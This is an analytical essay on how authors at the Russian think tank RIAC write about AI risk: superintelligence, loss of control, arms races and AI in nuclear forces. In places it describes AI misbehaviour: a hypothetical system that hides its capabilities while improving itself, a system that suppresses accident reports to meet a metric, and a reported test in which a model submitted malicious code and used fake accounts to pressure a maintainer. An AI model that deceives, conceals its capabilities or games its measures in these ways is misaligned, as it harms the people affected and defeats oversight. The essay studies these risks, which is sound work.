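# How Russian International Affairs Council authors write about AI risk, and what this shows about Russian expert opinion

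## What RIAC is and what it has published on AI

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC; in Russian, РСМД) is a non-profit foreign policy think tank in Moscow. It has published on artificial intelligence since the late 2010s, and some of its authors have asked whether AI could lead to catastrophe if machines escape human control, rival states rush AI into their armed forces, or people deliberately use it to do harm. RIAC is close to the Russian state, but most of the people who write for it on AI are engineers and academics with jobs elsewhere. Their articles are therefore neither official statements nor the work of complete outsiders.

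### A think tank with ministries among its founders

RIAC's *General Information* page traces the organisation to President Dmitry Medvedev's decree No. 59-rp of 2 February 2010. The founders were the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs (a big-business lobby) and the news agency Interfax. RIAC began work in 2011. Its first General Assembly met in the Foreign Ministry's Reception House, according to the news item *Russian International Affairs Council set to work*. RIAC describes itself as a link between the state, scholars, business and civil society.

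RIAC has kept its tie to the ministry, and Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, chairs its Board of Trustees. In greetings published for RIAC's tenth anniversary (RIAC, 2021), Lavrov wrote that the relationship gives RIAC's experts a sense of current diplomacy and helps diplomats keep up with recent research. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, praised RIAC for promoting Russia's interests abroad, while Nikolai Spassky of the state nuclear corporation Rosatom wrote that such institutions exist to supply "impartial expertise". The greetings show that senior officials regarded RIAC as a partner in their own work, though such messages are flattering by nature and prove little about quality.

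Igor Ivanov was RIAC's president until 31 March 2026. He had been Russia's foreign minister from 1998 to 2004 and then secretary of the Security Council until 2007. RIAC (2026) announced that he left at his own request and that its members elected Dmitri Trenin the same day. Trenin served for two decades in the Soviet and Russian armed forces and later directed the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian branch of an American think tank. The Russian government forced the center to close in April 2022. RIAC's director general is Ivan Timofeev, whom Anton Kazakov interviewed for the Russian news site Vesti in June 2026 in *Глава РСМД* ("The head of RIAC"). The Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior called RIAC "Kremlin-backed" in *New chief of Russia's premium think tank calls for positive balance* (2026), its report on Trenin's first interview as president.

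RIAC's funding is hard to trace. The meeting that elected Trenin also approved a financial plan for 2026–2028, but the announcement contains no figures, and the general information page names no donors. Two ministries are among the founders, so it is reasonable to guess that RIAC receives some state money. The Russian Science Foundation, which gives research grants, has also approved RIAC to organise its international expert reviews, according to the foundation's *Contact Information* page. None of these sources gives the size of RIAC's budget or the state's share of it.

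RIAC's stated aim is to give practical recommendations to the Russian ministries, agencies and organisations that deal with foreign policy. RIAC also trains young specialists and presents a Russian view at international meetings. An article on AI in its English edition may therefore be written for both officials in Moscow and foreign experts.

### Working Paper 44

RIAC's most substantial publication on AI is probably Working Paper 44, a collection by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018), *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and social consequences of the use of artificial intelligence technologies"). It is 60 pages long and has an unsigned introduction and five chapters, each by one author. Ivanov was editor-in-chief, and Timofeev was one of the issuing editors. RIAC printed 350 copies and put the full text online.

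| Chapter | Length | Author | Profession in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence: the time of the weak | 9 pages | Dmitry Sheftelovich | Researcher on autonomous decision-making systems, Technical University of Dortmund |
| Artificial intelligence: a blessing or a threat for humanity? | 7 pages | Anton Kolonin | AI developer (Aigents, SingularityNET) and lecturer at Novosibirsk State University |
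| AI nationalism and AI nationalisation | 20 pages | Sergey Karelov | Founder and chief technology officer of the company Witology |
| Brave new world without work | 7 pages | Nikolai Markotkin | RIAC manager for media and government relations, doctoral student at a sociology institute |
| Ethical and legal questions of artificial intelligence | 7 pages | Maxim Karlyuk | Legal researcher, Higher School of Economics |

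Karelov's chapter on AI and the nation state takes up two fifths of the chapter pages, while the only chapter whose title mentions a threat to humanity takes up seven pages. This is unsurprising for a foreign-policy think tank, and it is a first hint that fear of AI itself competes with fear of other states at RIAC.

Each author's profession partly explains what they worry about. Sheftelovich, who works on autonomous systems, focuses on how they fail. A pair of harmless-looking glasses can fool a face-recognition program, and an imperceptible change to a photograph can make a classifier mistake a panda for a monkey. Karlyuk, a lawyer, asks who pays when a system that learns from experience does something its makers never planned. He considers the law on animals, on companies and on sources of heightened danger (the Russian legal category that covers motor vehicles), and finds that none quite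 fits.

Kolonin came to the subject differently. He builds AI systems and was an architect at SingularityNET, an international project whose declared aim is general AI. The English version of his chapter, *Artificial Intelligence: A Blessing or a Threat for Humanity?*, begins with a group of conferences on human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and related subjects, hosted by the Czech Technical University in Prague in August 2018. The speakers included people from Microsoft, Facebook, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. So at least one RIAC author formed his view of AI's dangers partly through direct contact with Western researchers, well before chatbots made the subject popular.

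### The terms

Sheftelovich distinguishes between weak and strong AI, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Weak AI, or narrow AI, is an algorithm that solves specialised problems such as chess. Strong AI has a wider range and ideally can do at least what an adult human can, such as drawing conclusions and planning actions. He treats "strong AI" as another name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above. He points out that the border between weak and strong AI moves. At the start of 2016, people thought that the board game Go needed strong AI, but after the program AlphaGo beat a champion that March, Go became a problem for weak AI.

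Other RIAC authors use the terms differently. Evgeny Pashentsev, a scholar of psychological warfare, distinguishes general AI from strong AI, which he says would have something like consciousness, desires and a will of its own. "Strong AI" can thus mean a very capable tool in one article and a new kind of mind in another.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. It is difficult because a system can learn to do well on the measure its makers chose without doing what they wanted. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, an adviser to the PIR Center, a Russian think tank on international security, described one such case at a seminar, in which a system notices that it has passed human intelligence,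 hides the fact, and improves itself until intervention may be impossible (PIR Center, 2025).

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity could survive. The distinction matters here because a writer can fear a disastrous war or a collapse of public trust without thinking that the species is in danger.

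### The other articles and their authors

Working Paper 44 is part of a wider AI project that is now complete. On the project's English page, RIAC lists six analytical articles, two expert columns, an interview and a comment. The interview is with Maxim Fedorov, then vice-president for AI and mathematical modelling at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow. RIAC introduces the comment with a remark by Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, that AI will change human consciousness as the Enlightenment did. One column is about the malicious use of AI during a global crisis, and the other is an argument that states should cooperate to keep "anti-social actors" from misusing information technology.

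Kolonin wrote at least two of the six analytical articles. RIAC's *Anton Kolonin* page credits him with six articles over the years besides his chapter in the working paper, which makes him one of its main authors on the technology itself. In one he warns that Russia cannot hope to lead the world while it lags in very large neural networks. Another, undated on the page, discusses what large language models (the systems behind chatbots) still need to reach AGI. He says they need to stop making up answers, to adapt and keep learning, and to be interpretable, meaning that people can find out why a model produced a given output. A second technical author, Shumsky, of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, argues that AI is strategically the most important technology of the day. Both men see falling behind as a danger in itself, a view that is hard to reconcile with any call to slow down.

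Pashentsev is a professor and chief researcher at Saint Petersburg State University. His *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, which RIAC published in 2024, seems to be the newest long treatment of AI's dangers on its site. It grew out of a report by ten researchers from three countries on BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It also draws on a 2021–2023 project funded jointly by the Russian Foundation for Basic Research and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences. Pashentsev uses "malicious use of AI" (MUAI) to mean deliberate harm that people do with or through AI, and "psychological security" to mean the protection of people and societies from harmful manipulation of their minds. He also writes about AGI, strong AI and existential risks, but he focuses on people who use AI as a powerful tool to manipulate others.

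Military and arms-control specialists are prominent among RIAC's members. RIAC's *Individual Members* page lists Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired lieutenant-general who chairs the PIR Center and is a RIAC vice-president, and Andrey Zagorsky, who heads a department for disarmament and conflict resolution at a Moscow research institute. Such specialists have spent their careers on crises between nuclear powers, and they approach AI with those crises in mind.

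### Little on AI, and less on AGI, in 2025 and 2026

RIAC's recent output has mostly been about subjects other than AI. The events on its *News (Announcements, Reports)* page for the winter of 2025–26 deal chiefly with the Middle East and Russia's relations in Asia, and none is about AI. One of the items RIAC listed in April 2026 is about AI. It concerns the break-up of a global consensus on AI into competing philosophies of regulation, and the listing doesn't name its author. A listing that runs to September 2026 has no AI titles. The closest item is a round table on cybersecurity that RIAC held with a Pakistani university on 18 August.

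RIAC's most substantial recent item on AI is a repost of the introduction to *"Rewiring": Artificial Intelligence and Power in Global Politics*, a report by the Valdai Discussion Club, a Moscow forum whose managing foundation RIAC helped to set up. Timofey Bordachev, Sytnik and other Russian and Chinese authors wrote the report after a 2024–2025 Valdai programme, and it probably appeared in late 2025 or in 2026. It is about how AI adds to the power of states. In the introduction, Bordachev claims that the report is academically neutral and that nearly everything else on the subject is corporate or state propaganda. He does not mention AGI there.

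RIAC's published work on AGI therefore consists largely of Kolonin's articles and some passages in Pashentsev. A piece about regulation may include a paragraph on superintelligence that its title and summary don't mention, so it would be wrong to conclude that nobody at RIAC thinks about it. But RIAC held several events on the Middle East during the winter and none on the loss of control over AI, so it presumably doesn't regard that as an urgent question of foreign policy.

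### Contacts with foreign experts before and after 2022

On 29 October 2019 Steve Crown, a vice-president and deputy general counsel of Microsoft, lectured at RIAC on AI and human rights. RIAC also lists among its AI project's events a seminar on new technologies and international relations, which the Huayu analytical centre held in Beijing in September 2019. RIAC helped to organise a session on AI and global security at OpenTalks.AI, a large Moscow conference, and listed the ethical use of AI "to Avoid a New Arms Race" among the themes.

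RIAC still had good connections with Western institutions in December 2021. That month it received anniversary greetings from the French Institute of International Relations, the International Crisis Group, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Ernest Moniz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also sent greetings.

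Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by 2026 RIAC's visible partners had changed. In April it held a closed workshop on the Iran crisis with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a round table with the Synergia Foundation of Bangalore. In July it released a joint paper with the Brazilian Center for International Relations, and it also published a report with Fudan University in Shanghai that year. No American or West European institution appears as a co-host in these listings, and none of the joint events is about AI. The listings would not show private conversations, and some indirect links remain. Nan Hao, who wrote the second chapter of the Valdai report, held a fellowship in 2025–2026 with the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation concerned with nuclear weapons.

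The debate on AGI has probably lost more than a lecture or two. Russian specialists can still download Western papers, and Kolonin and Pashentsev clearly read them. Meetings are harder to replace, because they let a Russian specialist challenge a Western one on a weak argument or learn which fears researchers in the big laboratories take seriously.

### How far the evidence reaches

RIAC states in a disclaimer in Working Paper 44 that the opinions in it are exclusively the authors' personal views and research positions and may not coincide with RIAC's. The wording is standard, but the contents support it, since a developer, a lawyer and a media manager each wrote about what they knew. The unsigned introduction is the closest the volume comes to an institutional statement, and the disclaimer covers that too. Kolonin's warnings are therefore his own, and publication by RIAC does not make them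 the view of the Foreign Ministry or of "Russia".

The collection is also very small. It consists mostly of one working paper, a ten-item project and scattered later articles, and a few authors wrote much of the material on catastrophe. RIAC's editors chose the contributors, who are not a random sample of Russian experts. In his 2021 anniversary greeting, RIAC member Aleksey Maslov, who directs an institute at Moscow State University, credited RIAC and other think tanks with having "managed to consolidate the professional sentiment" on Russia's foreign policy. He meant this as praise and added that experts may still hold opposing opinions, but his remark is a reason to suspect that RIAC's authors agree with one another more than Russian specialists at large do.

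Since March 2022, spreading "false information" about the armed forces has been punishable in Russia by up to fifteen years in prison. Superintelligence and the dangers of American military AI are fairly safe topics under such a law. An author who thought Russia's military AI was reckless would have good reason to leave that out, or to make the point about another country's army. RIAC authors' silence on Russian weapons is therefore much weaker evidence of what they think than their silence on AGI, which they have no obvious reason to avoid.

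## Superintelligence and loss of control in RIAC writing

RIAC's authors have written little about machines that escape human control, and they disagree about whether a machine needs a mind to be a danger in itself. In Dmitry Sheftelovich's explanation, a badly chosen goal is enough. Evgeny Pashentsev thinks malice will come only from people until machines have something like desires and a will. Anton Kolonin's position is somewhere between theirs, and his emphasis has changed over the years.

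### A wrong goal and enough resources

The disagreement begins within Working Paper 44. In its unsigned introduction, the paper complains that the media, influenced by popular culture, present AI almost as a Pandora's box, and it calls such alarm groundless. Yet it then says that the prospect of strong AI, which could make conscious decisions by itself, calls the world order and the architecture of international security into question. Its practical worry is a new arms race.

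Nine pages later, Sheftelovich treated the supposedly groundless fear as a real research problem. He reported that scientists mainly worry that people might set the wrong goal for a strong AI that has large computing and material resources and takes no account of human interests. In science fiction, by contrast, he wrote that an AI usually decides at some point to destroy humanity.

This can happen without the machine hating anyone. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant tell a capable system to keep the number of reported accidents as low as possible. The system could make the plant safer, or it could block the reports. Blocking the reports may well be easier, and a system that runs the plant's communications could do it. The more resources the system has, the more such shortcuts it can take.

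Sheftelovich referred here to *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring the argument to a wide audience. Sheftelovich mentioned Bostrom's possible solutions without describing any of them, and his whole passage on the dangers of AI is four sentences long. He also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, but only for the term AGI. In the same volume, Sergey Karelov accepted that an AI arms race could end with a strong AI removing both rivals, though he thought a great war far more likely.

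### Kolonin's six threats and four remedies

Kolonin gave the fullest list of dangers in the working paper, and he arranged it by who or what is at risk:

1. **Individual people.** Someone could build autonomous weapons, such as drones for contract killings, and 3D-print them in bulk or in a home workshop. The AI in them wouldn't have to be general.
2. **A state.** A likely enemy could acquire weapons with more adaptive and autonomous AI, which would react faster and predict better.
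3. **The whole world.** States could enter a new arms race to make their weapons more intelligent, as the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem foretold.
4. **Anyone at all.** A system that sets its own goals could set ones that conflict with people's goals. It might be a weapon, but also an industrial or household machine.
5. **Society.** A small group could control automated production and shut most people out of it, which would widen social divisions and leave a mass of "superfluous people".
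6. **Humanity as a whole.** Global networks that process data and take decisions autonomously could have social effects that nobody can predict from experience. His example was China's social credit system.

The first three are military. Superintelligence has no entry of its own, and the threat he assigned to humanity as a whole concerns information networks.

Kolonin's warning about goals comes closest to the usual Western argument about loss of control. A system that sets its own goals would work faster than people, process more information and predict events better. If its goals conflicted with ours, it would therefore have many more ways to achieve its own. Kolonin regretted that the research community had not fully studied or understood the scale of the threat. This somewhat overlooked Bostrom's book, published four years earlier, but few people worked on the problem in 2018.

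Sheftelovich described people giving a machine a bad goal, while Kolonin described a machine arriving at one by itself. Alignment researchers worry about both failures, because a designer can specify the wrong goal and training can also produce one that nobody specified.

Kolonin used "conscious" goal-setting to mean something an engineer could build, although the phrase sounds like Pashentsev's position. In his chapter, consciousness is a working model of the world inside the system, which lets it try out strategies without acting on them. A machine could be conscious in this sense whether or not it felt anything. He expected this kind of consciousness to make AI much more effective, but also to bring extra risks and awkward questions about legal status.

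He proposed four remedies. He wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by inspections. He wanted states to fund research into explainable AI and into how systems form goals, so that people could program machines with values instead of rules and control their goals instead of their actions. He also called for wide public access to AI through mass education and open code, and for agreements between states to keep algorithms open to independent audit by international bodies, governments and private citizens.

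The most interesting proposal in the chapter, about goals and values, describes alignment without using the term. A list of forbidden actions can't cover everything a capable system might think of, but a system with the right goals wouldn't look for gaps in the list. However, nobody can identify a neural network's goals simply by inspecting it, and Kolonin gave no method for identifying them. Open code is more doubtful as a safety measure. It would let outsiders find faults and would stop a few companies from controlling the technology, but it would also help someone making killer drones in a home workshop. His examples of openness were Aigents and SingularityNET, both projects he works on.

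Kolonin regarded strong AI as a natural stage of evolution, like the formation of molecules from atoms and of organisms from cells, an idea he took from the cybernetician Valentin Turchin. He wrote that strong AI is inevitable unless civilisation perishes first, and he did not propose stopping its development. In the very long run he even saw it as humanity's salvation, since only non-biological forms of information could outlive the solar system and preserve the "information code" of our civilisation. This will not reassure readers who think that people matter more than their code. The argument also proves less than he wanted, because even if complexity tends to grow, people may still be able to choose how fast they build strong AI and what they learn about it first.

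### Kolonin after ChatGPT

Kolonin lost hope in the first of his remedies, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, within about four years. In a review of AI's progress, apparently written in late 2022, he judged that a ban "seems almost impossible", at least until the war in Ukraine ends and states rebuild the whole system of international security. He thought that drones had decided the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan and that manufacturers were making large profits.

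*New technological breakthroughs in AI*, his next long piece, is undated but mentions Italy's recent ban on ChatGPT, which puts it in the spring of 2023. Kolonin argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was not even a prototype of AGI, because its makers had designed it as a "perfect approximator" that predicts the next word in a text. It lacked logical reasoning, used too much energy and could not adapt to situations beyond its training data. He reported from a seminar of Russian-speaking AGI developers that the key missing ingredient was the ability to set goals. Chatbots only reacted to requests, while a fuller system would have its own aims and would shape its answers to steer the user in a direction that benefited the system.

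Kolonin now listed the ability of machines to set their own goals as the main thing that AGI developers still had to build, although in 2018 he had listed it as a threat. He recognized the problem and asked how much goal-setting people can delegate to future systems, and within what limits, but he did not answer the question.

He was more definite about weapons. He wrote that language models worked only in the digital world and posed "no obvious threat outside of it", so he worried more about the physical world. A drone could not carry the computers that a large model needed, he argued, but once engineers had made such models smaller and able to run on less power, a compact weapon could behave intelligently without a link to a server. This explains well how an existing weapon becomes more dangerous. But it gives too little weight to what a digital system can do through other people's computers,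 bank accounts and employees, although he had warned about AI-driven cybercrime earlier in the same article.

Kolonin also published two polls from the developers' Telegram channels. In one, on whether to ban networks smarter than GPT-4, 30% answered that bans wouldn't help and 24% that AI needed no bans at all. Only 4% wanted a ban because "robots will kill us all", half as many as wanted one because of cybercrime and cyberwar. Voters could presumably choose more than one answer, since the percentages add up to 115%. Kolonin did not say how many people voted, and those who did had joined a channel about building AGI, so the poll is weak evidence about Russian specialists in general. It does suggest that extinction was a minority worry in the circle he knew best.

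By about late 2024, Kolonin was writing mostly about trust. In his article on what language models still need to reach AGI, he distinguished explainable AI, which can explain a decision afterwards, from interpretable AI, whose knowledge people can inspect in advance. He proposed combining neural networks with "symbolic" AI, which stores knowledge as explicit concepts and logical relations. Experts could then extract what a network had learned, check it, and load verified knowledge back in.

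This would help with a medical system that had learned a false fact. It would help less with Sheftelovich's problem, because a system with perfectly accurate knowledge can use it for the wrong purpose. Kolonin mentioned a method for specifying goals in a structured way, but a clearly specified goal can still be a bad one. He did not return to his earlier idea of controlling machines through values.

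### Pashentsev's three stages

Pashentsev divides AI's development into three stages: narrow AI, which exists now and will keep improving; AGI, which may do people's work better and more cheaply than they can; and strong AI, by which he means AI with a mind and a will. He defines will as a command to oneself to fulfil one's desire. He argues that without this "subjectivity" there would be hardly any point in distinguishing strong AI from AGI.

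He writes that the malicious use of narrow AI and AGI will have an "exclusively anthropomorphic character", evidently meaning that people will be behind it. In his view, AI itself can become a malicious actor only with strong AI, and especially if harmful influences shape it. This fits his wider scheme, which sorts malicious use into three levels by how directly it targets people's minds and counts exaggerated horror stories about AI among the threats.

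He does not think AGI would be safe. He writes that people could easily turn it into a "multi-variant weapon of mass destruction", and that the same is true of a specialised research AI that creates new knowledge faster than any human. He also argues that if more actors can get hold of AGI than could get hold of nuclear weapons in 1945, somebody will order it, out of malice or mere ambition, to design a strong AI that is independent of humans, and it will probably succeed very quickly.

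Pashentsev ends with "existential risks facing humanity" and the need to avoid losing control over technology. He wants to avoid a "singularity", usually understood as a point at which technological change runs beyond human understanding or control. He argues that to do this, people must change physically and cognitively and organise society better. He doesn't explain how an improved human being would correct or stop a strong AI, so the phrase "lose control" is much less specific here than in the alignment literature.

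### Does a dangerous machine need a will?

Part of Pashentsev's claim is true by definition. Malice means wanting to do harm, so a machine that wants nothing can't be malicious. But a government deciding what to guard against cares about harm, whether or not it is malicious. On Sheftelovich's account, a strong AI with the wrong goal could do enormous harm without wanting anything in the human sense, as long as it was good at reaching that goal. Pashentsev's stages leave out this case because he treats AGI as a tool until it acquires a will, and until then he considers only who controls it.

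Pashentsev comes close to seeing the gap. He writes that some of the knowledge produced by his imagined research AI could destroy society "even without the participation of malicious actors". This would be an AI catastrophe with neither a human villain nor a conscious machine, but he gives it half a sentence before returning to human actors.

Evidence from current models also counts against Pashentsev. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, during a cybersecurity test, a leading model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Pashentsev could reply that people designed the test and switched off some safeguards, and they are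 responsible for that. But the model chose deception as a means, and this was dangerous whether or not the model was conscious.

Waiting for an AI to show signs of a will is an unreliable way to detect danger. Pashentsev himself imagines a computer-generated speaker that moves an audience to tears with the story of its enslavement and begs for freedom, all as somebody's bad joke. A machine without feelings might give such a performance, and a system with badly chosen goals might be dangerous without showing any sign of an inner life.

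### What they take from Western work

Pashentsev follows Western AI companies closely and is suspicious of them. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in February 2023 that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". He doesn't explain "misaligned" or mention that Altman's warning conflicts with Pashentsev's own view that malice at the AGI stage is purely human. He is more interested in why Altman later sounded calmer. He thinks this was hardly an accident, since it happened after Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had strengthened its position in the company.

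Commercial pressure may well have played a part, but his only evidence is the order of events. That order only partly fits his claim, because Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI a month before Altman published the warning. He has better support for his more general suspicion, citing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who admitted that the money pouring into AI had brought hype and some grifting.

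Anthropic, another American AI company, had written that it "remains to be determined" whether future systems will act independently or merely produce information for people. Pashentsev finds it hard to agree, because he expects somebody to order the creation of a strong AI as soon as AGI makes that possible. He is probably right that somebody would try, but Anthropic's remark was about how little anyone knew of the form AI would take, and a prediction about human ambition doesn't remove that uncertainty.

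He also cites the timelines from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The respondents estimated a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than the equivalent date in a similar survey a year before. But for the full automation of every occupation, respondents put the 50% date at 2116.

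Pashentsev leaves out the same researchers' answers about extinction. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But Pashentsev was writing about existential risks, so the extinction answers were the most relevant numbers in the survey. Including them would have shown his readers that the worry extends well beyond company heads with a commercial interest.

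Kolonin is similarly selective about *Situational Awareness*, the long essay on AGI that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He points out that the title is a military term and presents the essay as a call for total American dominance in AI. Aschenbrenner did want the United States to win the race. But he had also worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, as *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) notes, and he devoted a chapter to the unsolved problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. Kolonin does not mention this problem.

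Kolonin attributes the March 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models to the speed of events, the risks he has just listed (fraud, manipulation, the decay of human skills) and unknown future risks. He leaves out the signatories' question about whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The notes to his 2018 chapter include only one item with "AI safety research" in its title, an essay by the AGI developer Peter Voss called *AI Safety Research: A Road to Nowhere*.

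Technical alignment research is almost entirely missing from these texts. Kolonin mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. This is a standard way of making chatbots behave, but he discusses it only as a slow method of updating a model with new conversations. Kolonin, Sheftelovich and Pashentsev don't discuss how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do, how to test whether a model behaves well only because it expects someone to check, or how to build a system that accepts being switched off. None of them describes anything like the concealed self-improvement that Yulia Tseshkovskaya described at the PIR Center seminar.

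Professional interests probably explain more of this than lack of space, which can't be the whole reason because Kolonin also discusses probabilistic logic and a Soviet physiologist's theory of how organisms adapt. Kolonin wants machines that reason better, and Pashentsev wants people to be harder to manipulate. Shumsky thinks the main threat to Russia is that it will end up exporting raw data as well as crude oil, and he doesn't mention loss of control.

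### How the forecasts have aged

These authors made their forecasts between 2018 and 2024. In 2018 Sheftelovich declined to predict when strong AI would arrive. He compared it to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians some 350 years to prove, and he thought computers had no method of proving theorems that was much better than trying every possible chain of logic. Kolonin reported expert estimates of ten years to several decades. In late 2022 he was still comparing people who coax good results out of AI models to fortune-tellers stirring coffee grounds. A few months later, after ChatGPT, he wrote that the prospect of AI overtaking most humans in cognitive ability seemed much more realistic than it had a year before.

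Pashentsev guessed in 2024 that openly available models would catch up with GPT-4 in about a year, which was roughly right. But he overestimated GPT-5, which he expected to be able to hack any website.

By December 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work as agents, planning and carrying out many steps with little supervision, so Kolonin's description of chatbots that merely react to requests is out of date. People still assign the tasks, but the agents choose many of the intermediate goals. Businesses now routinely decide how much goal-setting to delegate, a question Kolonin raised in 2023 but did not answer.

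## War, state rivalry and malicious use as routes to catastrophe

RIAC's authors have written far more about disasters that people and governments would cause with AI than about machines acting on their own. The culprits they describe are rival states, armed forces that delegate too much judgement to software, and anyone who wants to manipulate a population.

### Karelov's arms race

Sergey Karelov opened his chapter in Working Paper 44 by writing that, until 2018, politicians and the media had worried about lost jobs, the ethics of driverless cars, cybersecurity and a "revolt of the machines". Those fears seemed minor, he wrote, once politicians and soldiers noticed two trends, which he called AI nationalism and AI nationalisation.

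AI nationalism, a term from an essay by the British investor Ian Hogarth, means that a country puts its own economic and military interests ahead of international cooperation, open platforms and the free movement of researchers. Karelov used "AI nationalisation" to mean that states would pool resources with private firms and turn the firms' work towards national advantage, as China was doing under its policy of "military-civil fusion", and not that they would seize companies. He saw both trends in all of the twenty or so national AI visions that governments had produced by August 2018. That was probably too sweeping, since he named only China, the United States, India, Britain and France as having announced a course of AI nationalism.

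He traced the nationalism partly to very high expectations of AI. Governments thought it would be as widely useful as electricity, and officers expected new kinds of weapons. Some also hoped to resolve nuclear deterrence in their own favour, on what Karelov called the old cowboy principle of shooting faster than the other man. He stressed that nobody had shown this was possible.

He called the other source technological entanglement. American companies ran AI laboratories in China, Chinese investors owned large stakes in Silicon Valley firms, and thousands of Chinese students attended the best American universities. Even the United States could hardly keep its technology from spreading abroad, which gave it a motive to restrict exports, investment and the movement of specialists.

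Karelov thought that both trends would eventually sustain themselves, as in any arms race. Even if AI progressed much less than people expected, governments would need a lot of time and effort to overcome their inertia. He didn't explain why, but presumably each government would be reacting to its rivals' programmes, whether or not those programmes worked.

He described two ways the race could end. The one he thought far more likely was a great war between the rivals, after which people would fight the next war with sticks and stones. The other was that the race would speed up AI development until it produced a strong AI, which would remove both rivals because it did not need them. He called this "the arrival of the forester", after a Russian joke in which two sides fight over a wood until the forester throws them both out.

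In the forester ending, people lose control of AI because governments that fear one another rush to build the system, though none of them wants the result. Karelov did not say why the forester would want both sides gone. The wrong goal that Dmitry Sheftelovich described in the same volume would be one reason, and a government in a race would have less time to check the goal it had set.

Karelov also did not explain how the race would lead to the great war, though his cowboy remark suggests one possibility. A government that believes its rival's AI will soon be able to find and destroy its nuclear missiles may decide to attack while it still can.

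But arms races can end in other ways. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades and came close to war more than once, but they also signed treaties that limited their missiles, and the Soviet Union then collapsed without a nuclear war. Karelov's claim that only two outcomes are possible leaves out endings like this, and it is less convincing than his claim about inertia.

### Code and missiles

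The Cold War treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles. Sheftelovich explained that this would be harder with software. A state can hardly hide the export of a cruise missile, and physics limits the missile's range, whereas code has no range and the same algorithm may be useful to a hospital and an army. Governments could restrict the research or forbid scientists to publish it, but he expected scientists to resist because they depend on international cooperation and large conferences.

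This argument is stronger for the software that steers a small drone than for the largest AI models, which need thousands of specialised chips. Governments can at least try to track those chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022.

Sheftelovich also warned that autonomous weapons could cause conflicts to escalate out of control, with unpredictable consequences. He gave no scenario, but some of his examples suggest one. Short-range air and missile defences already fire without a human decision because people react too slowly, and modern anti-ship missiles can divide up targets among themselves. If two hostile fleets relied on such systems, one mistaken shot could trigger automatic return fire before any officer understood what had happened.

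He thought this danger justified limits on autonomous weapons even without the moral case against "killer robots". By early 2018, talks at the United Nations had produced no mutual obligations. States found autonomous weapons hard to define, already owned air defences that might count as such weapons, and did not want to give up a promising technology.

RIAC took part in a session on avoiding an arms race at the OpenTalks.AI conference in February 2018. According to RIAC's notice, Andrey Kortunov, then its director general, spoke alongside Esther Dyson, a board member of the Russian internet company Yandex, and Olga Afanasyeva, chief operating officer of the AI company GoodAI. The other two speakers also came from business and technology. RIAC listed no military officer or weapons engineer among the speakers, who were mainly people who build or finance civilian technology. It didn't record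 what they said.

### AI in nuclear forces

RIAC's most detailed article on military AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, apparently from 2019. Dmitry Stefanovich of the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow wrote it after a workshop on machine learning in nuclear forces, sponsored by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Pathfinder Foundation.

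Some of the uses he described are mundane. In 2015, Russian specialists proposed an automated supply system for mobile missile units. In 2018, others presented a neural network, tested on air conditioners, that predicts when missile components will wear out.

Other uses are much closer to a launch. In early warning, AI would estimate the size, source and possible purpose of an attack and predict the damage. It would then help commanders move their forces out of danger and plan retaliation. It could also pick targets, distribute warheads among them and guide hypersonic gliders. Stefanovich also saw a role for it in Poseidon, an underwater drone that can carry a very large nuclear warhead.

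Stefanovich warned that officers may remain in the chain of decision but base their whole view of a situation on a machine's conclusions. A person who approves each step then adds very little, and an enemy who corrupts the machine's data also misleads the officer. He thought this dependence more threatening than openly replacing people. He also accepted that Poseidon drones would be very dangerous if they got out of control or clashed with an opponent's drones, and he wanted states to agree on ways to prevent such incidents.

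He was calmer about Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. He called a fully autonomous launch a theoretical possibility and wrote that a human always remains in the chain. But he also wrote that full automation is technically feasible, and that states might again consider delegating the decision to machines if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. A crisis seems the worst time to remove the last human check, but he did not argue against doing so.

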